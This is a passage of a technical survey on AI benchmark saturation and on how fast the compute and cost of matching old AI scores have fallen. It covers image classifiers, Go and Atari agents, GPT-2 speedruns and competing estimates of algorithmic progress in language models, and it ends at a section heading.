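*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, tracked the record score on each benchmark over time. A program sorted the curves by shape into three patterns: steady growth, early gains followed by a plateau, and a long plateau followed by a jump. The record score on ImageNet grew steadily over the period.

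The results depend heavily on the version of the survey. The first version, from March 2022, covered 1,688 benchmarks in vision and language but sorted only 115 curves, all measuring accuracy. The version published that November covered 3,765 benchmarks and sorted 1,079 curves, using every type of score.

| Pattern | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 23 (20%) | 460 (43%) |
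| Stagnation or saturation | 81 (70%) | 378 (35%) |
| Stagnation, then a jump | 11 (10%) | 241 (22%) |

The first version of the paper concluded that most benchmarks quickly level off. In the published version, only about a third did, and the text says a "significant fraction" rather than most. More than a fifth of the curves jumped after a plateau, a pattern the first version called rare. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has reached its ceiling.

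Neither version separates saturation from stagnation. Ott and colleagues point out that a record can stop rising because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest or the benchmark has no room left for higher scores. They estimate that their data contained only about a third of the papers that set new records, and missing records can make a curve look flatter than it was. The published version required at least five record scores over at least a year, which would exclude a benchmark that models solved after only two or three records. Most of the data also predates today's general language models.

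### What saturation does to measured trends

A saturated benchmark cannot show how much the best models have improved since they reached its ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that this prevents meaningful comparisons between models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and o1. Tracking progress over a longer period requires combining several tests.

Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, but scores from before and after a change of tests can't be compared directly. When it replaced three tests in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported, although the models had not become worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June because it no longer separated the leading models, and removed GPQA Diamond in September. By November, none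 of the ten tests in the January version remained in its original form, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis had even replaced Humanity's Last Exam, which had a low saturation index in Akhtar and colleagues' data, with a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond.

Scores from different versions of such an index are not comparable. Raschka's (2026) gallery of language models therefore records them separately and lists a model as having no current score if Artificial Analysis has tested it only on an older version.

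Researchers can link two tests using models that have taken both. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, model B scores 95% on the old test and 20% on a new one, and model C scores 70% on the new one. Model B's scores show that C is well ahead of A. But the gains of 45 and 50 points can't be added, because a point on one test may represent more progress than a point on the other. Putting them on one scale requires a statistical model of how hard each test is, which is how the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. The link also depends on model B's score on the old test, which is an imprecise measure of its ability because it is close to the test's ceiling.

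Another approach is to measure every task in the same unit, the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates this time for each task and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%. Researchers can add longer tasks without changing the unit.

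Even so, this scale saturates if a model completes nearly all the tasks, because there are then too few failures to show where its chance of success drops to 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Estimates for existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A month later, METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated too, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration in time horizons in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

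Saturation is less of a problem for measuring catch-up cost. To find out how much cheaper it has become to score 80% on an old test, researchers only need to know which models reach 80% and what they cost, even if the best models are tied at 98%. But testers have to keep running the old test on new, cheaper models, and they often stop once it no longer distinguishes the best models. Artificial Analysis has retired MATH-500, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and LiveCodeBench from its active reporting, so its data can no longer show how cheaply new models match old scores on them.

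## How much faster and cheaper has it become to train the same system again?

Training a new system to match an old one's score is the most direct way to measure catch-up cost, because the target stays fixed. The savings have been large, but the factors in the table measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Only the Go and Atari targets are human-level scores.

| Target | Period | What fell | Factor | Halving time |
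|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's score on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | operations | 44× | 16 months |
| ResNet-50's score on ImageNet | 2017–2018 | dollars | 184× | under 2 months |
| An early neural translator's English–French score | 2014–2017 | operations | 61× | 6 months |
| AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go | 2017–2018 | operations | 8× | 4 months |
| Human scores on 57 Atari games | 2020–2022 | frames of play | about 200× | 4 months |
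| GPT-2's score on 22 language tests | 2019 – January 2026 | dollars | about 590× | 9 months |
| A small GPT-2's accuracy at predicting web text | May 2024 – October 2026 | minutes on eight chips | about 400× | 3 months |

### Image classifiers

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. Hernandez and Brown trained each network from scratch and counted the compute used until it identified 79.1% of pictures correctly within five guesses. That was the score of their own copy of AlexNet, not of the competition entry, which combined several networks. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of training pictures and the number of passes through them.

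Training AlexNet took 90 passes through 1.28 million pictures, at 0.77 billion operations per picture. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. With about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per picture, it needed 44 times less computation. Including the work of adjusting the weights, which triples the count, the total fell from about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to 6 × 10¹⁵.

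Later systems reduced training computation in different ways. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used more than twice as many operations per picture as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes through the training data. The first ShuffleNet, designed for phones, needed 3.8 times fewer passes and 5.5 times fewer operations per picture than AlexNet.

The 44× figure is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30×. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, often improved the newer networks' results by a factor of two to four. For the higher score of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving over about four years. They report a halving time of 17 months, although a tenfold fall in exactly four years gives about 14 months. Both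 are close to the 16 months for AlexNet.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, arrived at a faster rate, with compute for a given accuracy halving every nine months. They retrained nothing. They fitted an equation to the results of published ImageNet models, in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training pictures and the year. If *a* is the effect of one unit of (logarithmic) compute and *b* the effect of one year of better methods, then:

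halving time in years = ln 2 × *a* / *b*

The central estimates of 0.154 and 0.159 give about eight months. The headline figure of nine months is the average across repeated fits to resampled data, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

The halving time also depends on the chosen score. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on the first guess, 6.7 months for 80% and only 0.7 months for 88%. The last figure means little because 88% is so close to the record. Older methods could hardly reach it with any amount of compute, so almost any method that does reach it appears to use far less compute.

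Erdil and Besiroglu partly attribute the gap between their nine-month estimate and the earlier 16-month one to AlexNet's low score. Their own figures don't support this, because AlexNet's first-guess accuracy was about 63%, and they estimate less than eight months for scores near that level. They also point to faster software libraries, but these speed up operations without reducing their number, and both teams mostly calculated compute from the network's design and the number of passes. The simplest reading is that the two results do not conflict, since 16 months lies well inside the interval around the 2022 estimate.

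### Minutes, dollars and the number of chips

DAWNBench, a contest Stanford University launched in 2017, ranked entries by the time and money needed to train an image classifier to ResNet-50's level, about 93% accuracy with five guesses per image. Hernandez and Brown report that the lowest cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. The number of operations needed to reach that score fell only tenfold in four years, so most of the 184-fold drop in cost must have come from newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and software that kept the chips busier. By 2021, the cost had fallen to $5, according to the figures from Pilz and colleagues given earlier. This further drop of only 2.5-fold in about three years suggests that the first entries were wasteful.

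Some of the fastest runs used very large numbers of chips. In 2018, a team from the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University trained ResNet-50 in 6.6 minutes on 2,048 graphics chips. That adds up to about 225 hours of chip time, or more than nine days of work for a single chip.

The successor to DAWNBench is MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. It measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. MLCommons (2026) announced the latest round, version 6.0, in June. NVIDIA lists its winning times on seven tasks, none of which is an ImageNet classifier. Chip-hours give four of them a different order:

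| Model | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (language) | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (language) | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (language) | 512 | 7.43 | 63 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 512 | 17.1 | 146 |

FLUX.1 took the longest but used about half as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3. These times also do not show how much computing it takes to train such models from start to finish. DeepSeek-V3's original run in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, ten thousand times as many as the contest entry. Newer chips cannot explain such a difference, so the contest must cover only a small part of the full training.

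Comparing systems with the same number of chips gives a better indication of the real saving. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times faster than the preceding GB200 systems at the same scale. At that speedup, a customer saves money only if the newer chips cost less than 1.6 times as much per hour.

Some contests avoid the problem by fixing the hardware. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, and entrants race to train a network to 94% accuracy on a single chip. In 2024, the researcher Keller Jordan cut the record to 3.3 seconds, then to 2.6 with a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. Andrej Karpathy, who later co-founded OpenAI, got about 94% when he labelled the pictures by hand in 2011. Training a network to a human-level score on this benchmark therefore costs well under a cent in rented computing.

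### Go and Atari

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero, a more general program that also plays chess, matched AlphaGo Zero at Go roughly a year later with about an eighth of the compute. AlphaGo Zero's full training run took 4.4 times as many operations as AlphaZero's, and AlphaZero matched it after 390,000 of its own 700,000 training steps. Hernandez and Brown lacked the information to include the original AlphaGo. They also caution that the rate may not be typical, because a single research group made these gains in a short time.

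The programmer David Wu released KataGo in 2019. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 chips, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Before each move in a self-play game, such a program searches ahead, running its network hundreds of times, so generating games takes most of the compute. KataGo searches briefly on most moves and thoroughly on a random minority, which yields more finished games for the same compute.

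KataGo also learns more from each game. AlphaZero's network learns which moves the search rated best and who won. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board, so it gets feedback on hundreds of details as well as the result. Other changes let the network take in the whole board at once and gave it some hand-written knowledge of Go. Wu removed the main changes one at a time and found that each had made training about 1.25 to 1.65 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about nine, so much of the fiftyfold saving comes from choices that Wu did not test separately.

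For Atari video games, the best-known reduction is in the amount of play a system needs to reach a given score. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard set, using nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of play at normal speed. DeepMind's 2022 successor, MEME, did the same with 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

That is about 200 times less experience, but compute may not have fallen as much. A system can store frames and learn from each one many times, or use a larger network, and both take more operations per frame. If the new system used ten times as many operations per frame, its compute would fall only 20-fold. A developer training a robot in the real world might accept that trade-off, because real-world experience is slow and expensive to collect. In a simulated game, frames are cheap to generate, so the number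 of operations matters more.

### Language models of GPT-2's quality

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has become a standard target in contests to retrain a model cheaply. Its quality is fixed and well known but far from human level, so these contests show how much the cost of retraining an old model has fallen, not the cost of reaching human-level performance.

Karpathy tracks the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. In figures quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the original training at 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which would have cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat program passed GPT-2's combined score on 22 language tests after 3.04 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, for about $73. The halving time follows from the start and end figures:

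1. The cost fell by a factor of 43,000 / 73, or about 589, in seven years.
2. The seventh root of 589 is about 2.49, so the cost fell 2.49× per year.
3. The halving time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 2.49, or about 9.1 months.

The run was 55 times faster even though it used a quarter as many chips, and each chip-hour cost $3 instead of $8. Together, these changes account for roughly the full 589-fold drop in cost (55 × 4 × 8/3 ≈ 587).

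Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the lower cost to better chips, software, algorithms and training text. In *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, Hans Gundlach tried to separate some of these causes, using an earlier replication from 2024 that cost $672. Gundlach attributes a roughly 10-fold reduction in cost to cheaper computing and a roughly 3-fold reduction to fewer operations, which leaves a factor of a little over 2 for everything else, including better use of the chips. These numbers are rough because OpenAI never published how long the original training took, and Gundlach warns that some inputs could be off by a factor of four.

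The nanochat record had fallen to 1.65 hours by June 2026, according to *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), a machine-written log. A run of that length would cost about $40 at the January price.

A second contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, uses the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It started from a program by Karpathy that trained the model on 10 billion tokens of web text in 90 minutes, using eight of NVIDIA's older A100 chips (Willison, 2024). The same run takes 45 minutes on the contest's eight H100 chips. The target is a loss of 3.28 on web text kept out of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27, as a geometric average.

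*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the early records and the changes behind them, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists those since January 2025. The table shows some of the main steps.

| Date | Time | Main changes since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | better learning rate; new way of encoding word positions |
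| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, the new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | improved Muon; updated network layers |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 min | shortcuts between layers; attention limited to a window of nearby text |
| January 2025 | 2.9 min | 8-bit numbers in the output layer; smaller batches of text |
| 2026 | 67.6 s | dozens of small changes to the network, optimizer and code |
| 2026 | 39.9 s | more 8-bit arithmetic; shallower network; large learned table of word sequences |
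| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | hints from a lookup table of text |

Jordan estimates that Muon, an optimizer from the CIFAR-10 contest, needs about a third less text than the usual optimizer for the same result and adds less than 2% to the running time. By early 2025, the program in the language-model contest took 3 minutes and trained on 0.73 billion tokens, down from 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens at the start. Time had fallen 15-fold and text almost 14-fold, so nearly all of the speed-up came from learning more from each token.

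Progress was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record training time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

The latest record differs in kind from the earlier ones because its model gets hints from a table. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur only a few times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, whereas Brunborg's has 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases. The combined system meets the target loss of 3.28, but a model that relies on the table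 has not learned the same things as one that meets the target by itself. The record of 67.6 seconds, about 40 times faster than the starting time, is a safer measure of how much cheaper it has become to train the same sort of model.

The 40-fold gain in little more than two years overstates the pace of invention, because the starting program was close to the 2019 design and the contestants could apply five years of published ideas within months. Gundlach spreads the gains over the whole period since 2019 and finds that, with the training text held constant, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 per year. At that rate it halves about every 17 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet.

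Savings on a small model may also shrink on a larger one. In October 2024, when training the contest's small model was about 3.5 times faster than at the start, Jordan applied the same program to a model with 1.5 billion weights. It matched the largest GPT-2 on one language test for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Jordan expects some of the contest's tricks not to work at larger scales. Estimates of the savings for modern language models therefore need evidence from much bigger training runs.

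### The cost of finding the recipe

All these figures cover only the final training run. The first team to reach a score also pays for failed designs, trial runs and months of work, while later teams start from a published recipe. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that AlexNet took several months of work in 2012 but can be written in a dozen lines of code with modern software.

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, for ten months while its developers modified the network and the game itself kept changing. They then trained a new copy from scratch on the final version of the game. Hernandez and Brown report that the new copy reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute, although they could not tell how much of the original compute was due to the changes in the game.

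The cost of a final training run can also leave out an expensive search for the design or settings it uses. An automated search through many possible networks produced much of the design of EfficientNet, which set the 44× record on ImageNet, and the 44× doesn't include the compute for that search. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a search the company ran in May 2026, in which two AI agents looked for better optimizer settings for the small GPT-2. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours to cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or by 2%. At the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid, the search would have cost about $42,000, nearly as much as training the original GPT-2.

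## How fast is the training compute behind a given language-model score falling?

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given language-model score is falling range from about 3× to about 60× per year. After one year, a developer would need about a third of the original compute at the low end and less than 2% of it at the high end. Retraining the largest GPT-2 now costs less than $100, but leading language models are far too expensive for researchers to retrain each year, so they estimate the rate from models that developers have already released. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, still cited the whole range in August 2026.

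### Two methods

Researchers need each model's release date, its training compute, and a measure of its performance. They then fit either a line or a statistical model to this data.

Line fitting starts with a fixed score. The researcher finds the first model that reached it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before, then draws a line through these models on a chart of compute against date. If one model reaches the score with 10²⁴ FLOP and another does so 18 months later with 10²³, the compute needed has fallen tenfold in that time, or about 4.6× per year.

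Researchers can estimate the rate by fitting a statistical model, an equation that links performance to compute and date, to all the language models at once, including those that never set a record. This avoids having to choose a score, a choice that changed the halving time for image classifiers about tenfold. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model to average over such differences between scores. But the method needs a lot of data, and it assumes a particular scaling law (an equation for how performance improves with resources) that is unlikely to be exactly right.

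### A scaling law with a date in it

The best-known estimate, a halving about every eight months, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started from a scaling law for loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make every weight and every token worth more each year. In year *Y*, a model performs as if it had *N*′ weights and *D*′ tokens:

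*N*′ = *N* × exp(*p*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*′ = *D* × exp(*q*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y*₀ is a reference year, and *p* and *q* are the rates of progress. With *N*′ and *D*′ in the scaling law, the number of weights needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / *p* years, and the number of tokens halves every ln 2 / *q* years. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two reductions multiply, and compute halves every ln 2 / (*p* + *q*) years. For example, if the weights needed halve every 24 months and the tokens every 12 months, compute halves every 8 months.

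Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the training compute needed to reach a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 2.7× per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the yearly fall with updated data and got 1.5× to 64×, although the central estimate stayed at about 3×.

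The estimate describes past progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It excludes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Much of the progress since late 2024 came from reasoning models, so the past rate may not hold for current models.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. That figure looks implausibly exact, and Ho and colleagues saw no gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Nobody trained a 2014 design on the compute of 2023, so we don't know how much it would have needed to match a modern model. Over the same years, developers increased the compute they used about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the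 rest to better methods.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks test such abilities more directly, but most saturate too soon to provide a long record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many benchmarks into a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *H* and a slope *s*, so that:

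score = σ(*s*(*C* − *H*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a model with a capability of 1.5 scores 12% and one with 2.5 scores 88%. Models with capabilities of 3.5 and 4 would both score more than 99%, so only a harder benchmark could distinguish them.

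A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that took several of the tests let the program place all the benchmarks on one scale despite the missing scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

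On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The public index expresses the same idea in larger numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

A single number cannot show differences between skills. Several Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well. Still, the scale provides a much longer record for line fitting and statistical models than any one benchmark could.

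### From capability to compute

To get a rate of progress, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The estimate treats a model's capability as *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with ln *F*, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The value of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed at that value, *b* rose by 0.297 per year among the leading models. This rise allows ln *F* to fall by 0.297 / 0.168 per year without any loss of capability, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

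This figure is very sensitive to *k* because *k* appears inside an exponential. Llama 2 alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4× per year, whereas Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and 20× per year. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Including the uncertainty in each family widens the range to between 1× and 50× per year.

Ho and colleagues also ran a regression that estimated the effects of compute and date together, which gave 20× per year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. Because compute and methods improved at the same time, a regression can easily attribute gains from one to the other. When they estimated *k* from all models rather than from the Llama families, the rate dropped to between 2.7× and 3.5× per year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope drawn through all of them overstates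 the effect of compute.

Line fitting gave a median fall in training compute of 10× per year, but the results for ten overlapping capability bands ranged from 2× to 400×. Compute appeared to fall 400× per year for models with a capability between 1.2 and 1.5, but 10× per year for those between 1.4 and 1.7. These bands are so similar that the difference must come mostly from which few models happened to be in each.

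*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured performance with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and fitted a separate line for each of a series of scores. The median rate of decline was 16× per year, or a halving about every three months. The headline figure of 60× is a weighted geometric mean of the rates, with weights that Scher chose by judgement.

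The average is much higher than the median because extreme values pull it up. Epoch AI points out that one score gave a rate of 30,000× per year. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, that rate is 4.5, compared with 1.2 for the median. The median is therefore the safer summary. Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37% if methods stay the same. They then compared the actual growth in time horizons with the growth that extra compute could explain.

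As a rough illustration, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 3.3× per year. Without better methods, compute would have to grow by about 14× per year to produce that gain. If compute grows by 4×, better methods must account for the remaining factor of 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate 3.5× per year, which Epoch AI rounds to 3×, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. They caution that the estimate relies on only two model families.

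### When two developers look like a trend

All these estimates compare models released at different dates, so they may count differences between developers as progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues use this pair to show how line fitting can go wrong.

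The two companies had been developing their models in parallel, so the fivefold difference mostly reflects OpenAI getting more out of its compute than xAI did, rather than methods improving that much in a month. The error is largest when the models are released close together, because annualizing the rate compounds a fixed difference between developers. If the same two models had come out two years apart, the implied rate would have been an unremarkable 2.2× per year.

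*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a related problem with statistical models. At any given time, some developers have better methods than others, and developers decide how much text and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. The 2024 equation leaves out these differences because it makes the quality of methods depend only on the date.

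The bias can make the estimated rate of progress too low or too high. If the developers with the most training text also have the best methods, the equation attributes some of the gains from methods to the text rather than to the passage of time, and the estimate is too low. If developers with excellent methods can lead with a modest amount of text, while weaker rivals use more to compensate for poor methods, extra text appears to achieve little, and the estimate is too high. In simulations with true progress of 45% per year, Whitfill got estimates of 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in one of the second.

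The estimated rate of progress may be too high, because the 2024 fit puts the scaling-law exponent β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed put it at about 0.37. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the compute needed for a given score would fall by only about 10% per year, or a factor of 1.12.

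Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, accepted in an Epoch AI newsletter that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with the retraining evidence in the previous section. Contestants reduced the operations needed to train a small GPT-2 by about 1.6× per year with the training text held constant, and the rate for image classifiers was similar. Those models were small, but the savings come from actual training runs and don't depend on a fitted exponent. The objection therefore greatly weakens confidence in the exact figure of eight months, but it doesn't show that progress was close to zero.

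### How much developers differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences directly. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They then explained each model's score *y* on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, with a regression:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

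Ten times more compute raises the left side by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Any other term of size *d* has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 raised to the power *d* / 0.79. The period term, which represents progress that all developers share, rose by 0.69 between the earliest and latest periods. This had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 7.5.

The differences between developers were larger, at up to 61×. Compared with a group of small developers, the Chinese company DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even after allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as its models at the 10th. A developer could look efficient because it trains its models towards this kind of test rather than because it has better general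 methods.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest training run that reached a modest score of 15%. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

Better methods did much less to raise the top score. From Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, enough on its own to explain the whole gain in score. The exact multiple is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute. The regression uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas Bengio and colleagues say only that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶. When Mertens and colleagues left out such estimates, compute was still the main source of gains in the top score.

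### Why the estimates disagree

Converted to annual rates, these results cover almost the whole range of published estimates. Shared progress of 7.5× took a little over a year and a half, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, or about 3.4× per year. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls in the smallest training run each took at most 26 months, so their annual rates were at least 6× and 60×.

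The gap between 3.4× and 60× therefore exists largely because researchers are measuring different things. Shared progress is how much a typical developer improved. The smallest training run to reach a score reflects the most efficient model anyone built, so it also falls when a better developer takes over the record. In the 50-fold case, shared progress and the change from Google to Nvidia contributed about equally, roughly 7× each. The record also falls as more models are released. If efficiency varies widely between models, the best of a thousand will usually be more efficient than the best of a hundred, even if nobody's methods have improved.

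| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 8.4 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro, typical developer | 3.4× | not given | 6.8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | capability scale, leading models | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 months |
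| Same paper, line fitting | capability scale, smallest runs | 10× | 2–400× | 3.6 months |
| Same paper, regression | capability scale, compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× | 2.8 months |
| MIRI, median | Intelligence Index, smallest runs | 16× | not given | about 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Intelligence Index, smallest runs | 60× | not given | about 2 months |

The three estimates that follow the smallest runs are all 10× or higher, while most of the others are 6× or lower. The regression at 20× is an exception, and it is the estimate most likely to mix the effects of compute and methods. Part of the gap could be a real acceleration, since the 2024 estimate goes back to 2012 and Scher's begins in 2023, but the ranges are too wide to tell.

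The smallest run is the relevant measure for estimating when a group with a small budget could reach an old score, because only one efficient developer has to succeed. Shared progress is a better guide to how much a company will save on its own next training run, because the company cannot count on matching its most efficient rival.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues partly addresses Whitfill's objection, because it allows developers to differ and still finds progress shared among them. But its 7.5× estimate is not very stable. The whole gain appears between the models released up to September 2023 and those released from October 2023 to June 2024, with none afterwards. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only about 2.2× over the full period, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

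### A rate of several times per year

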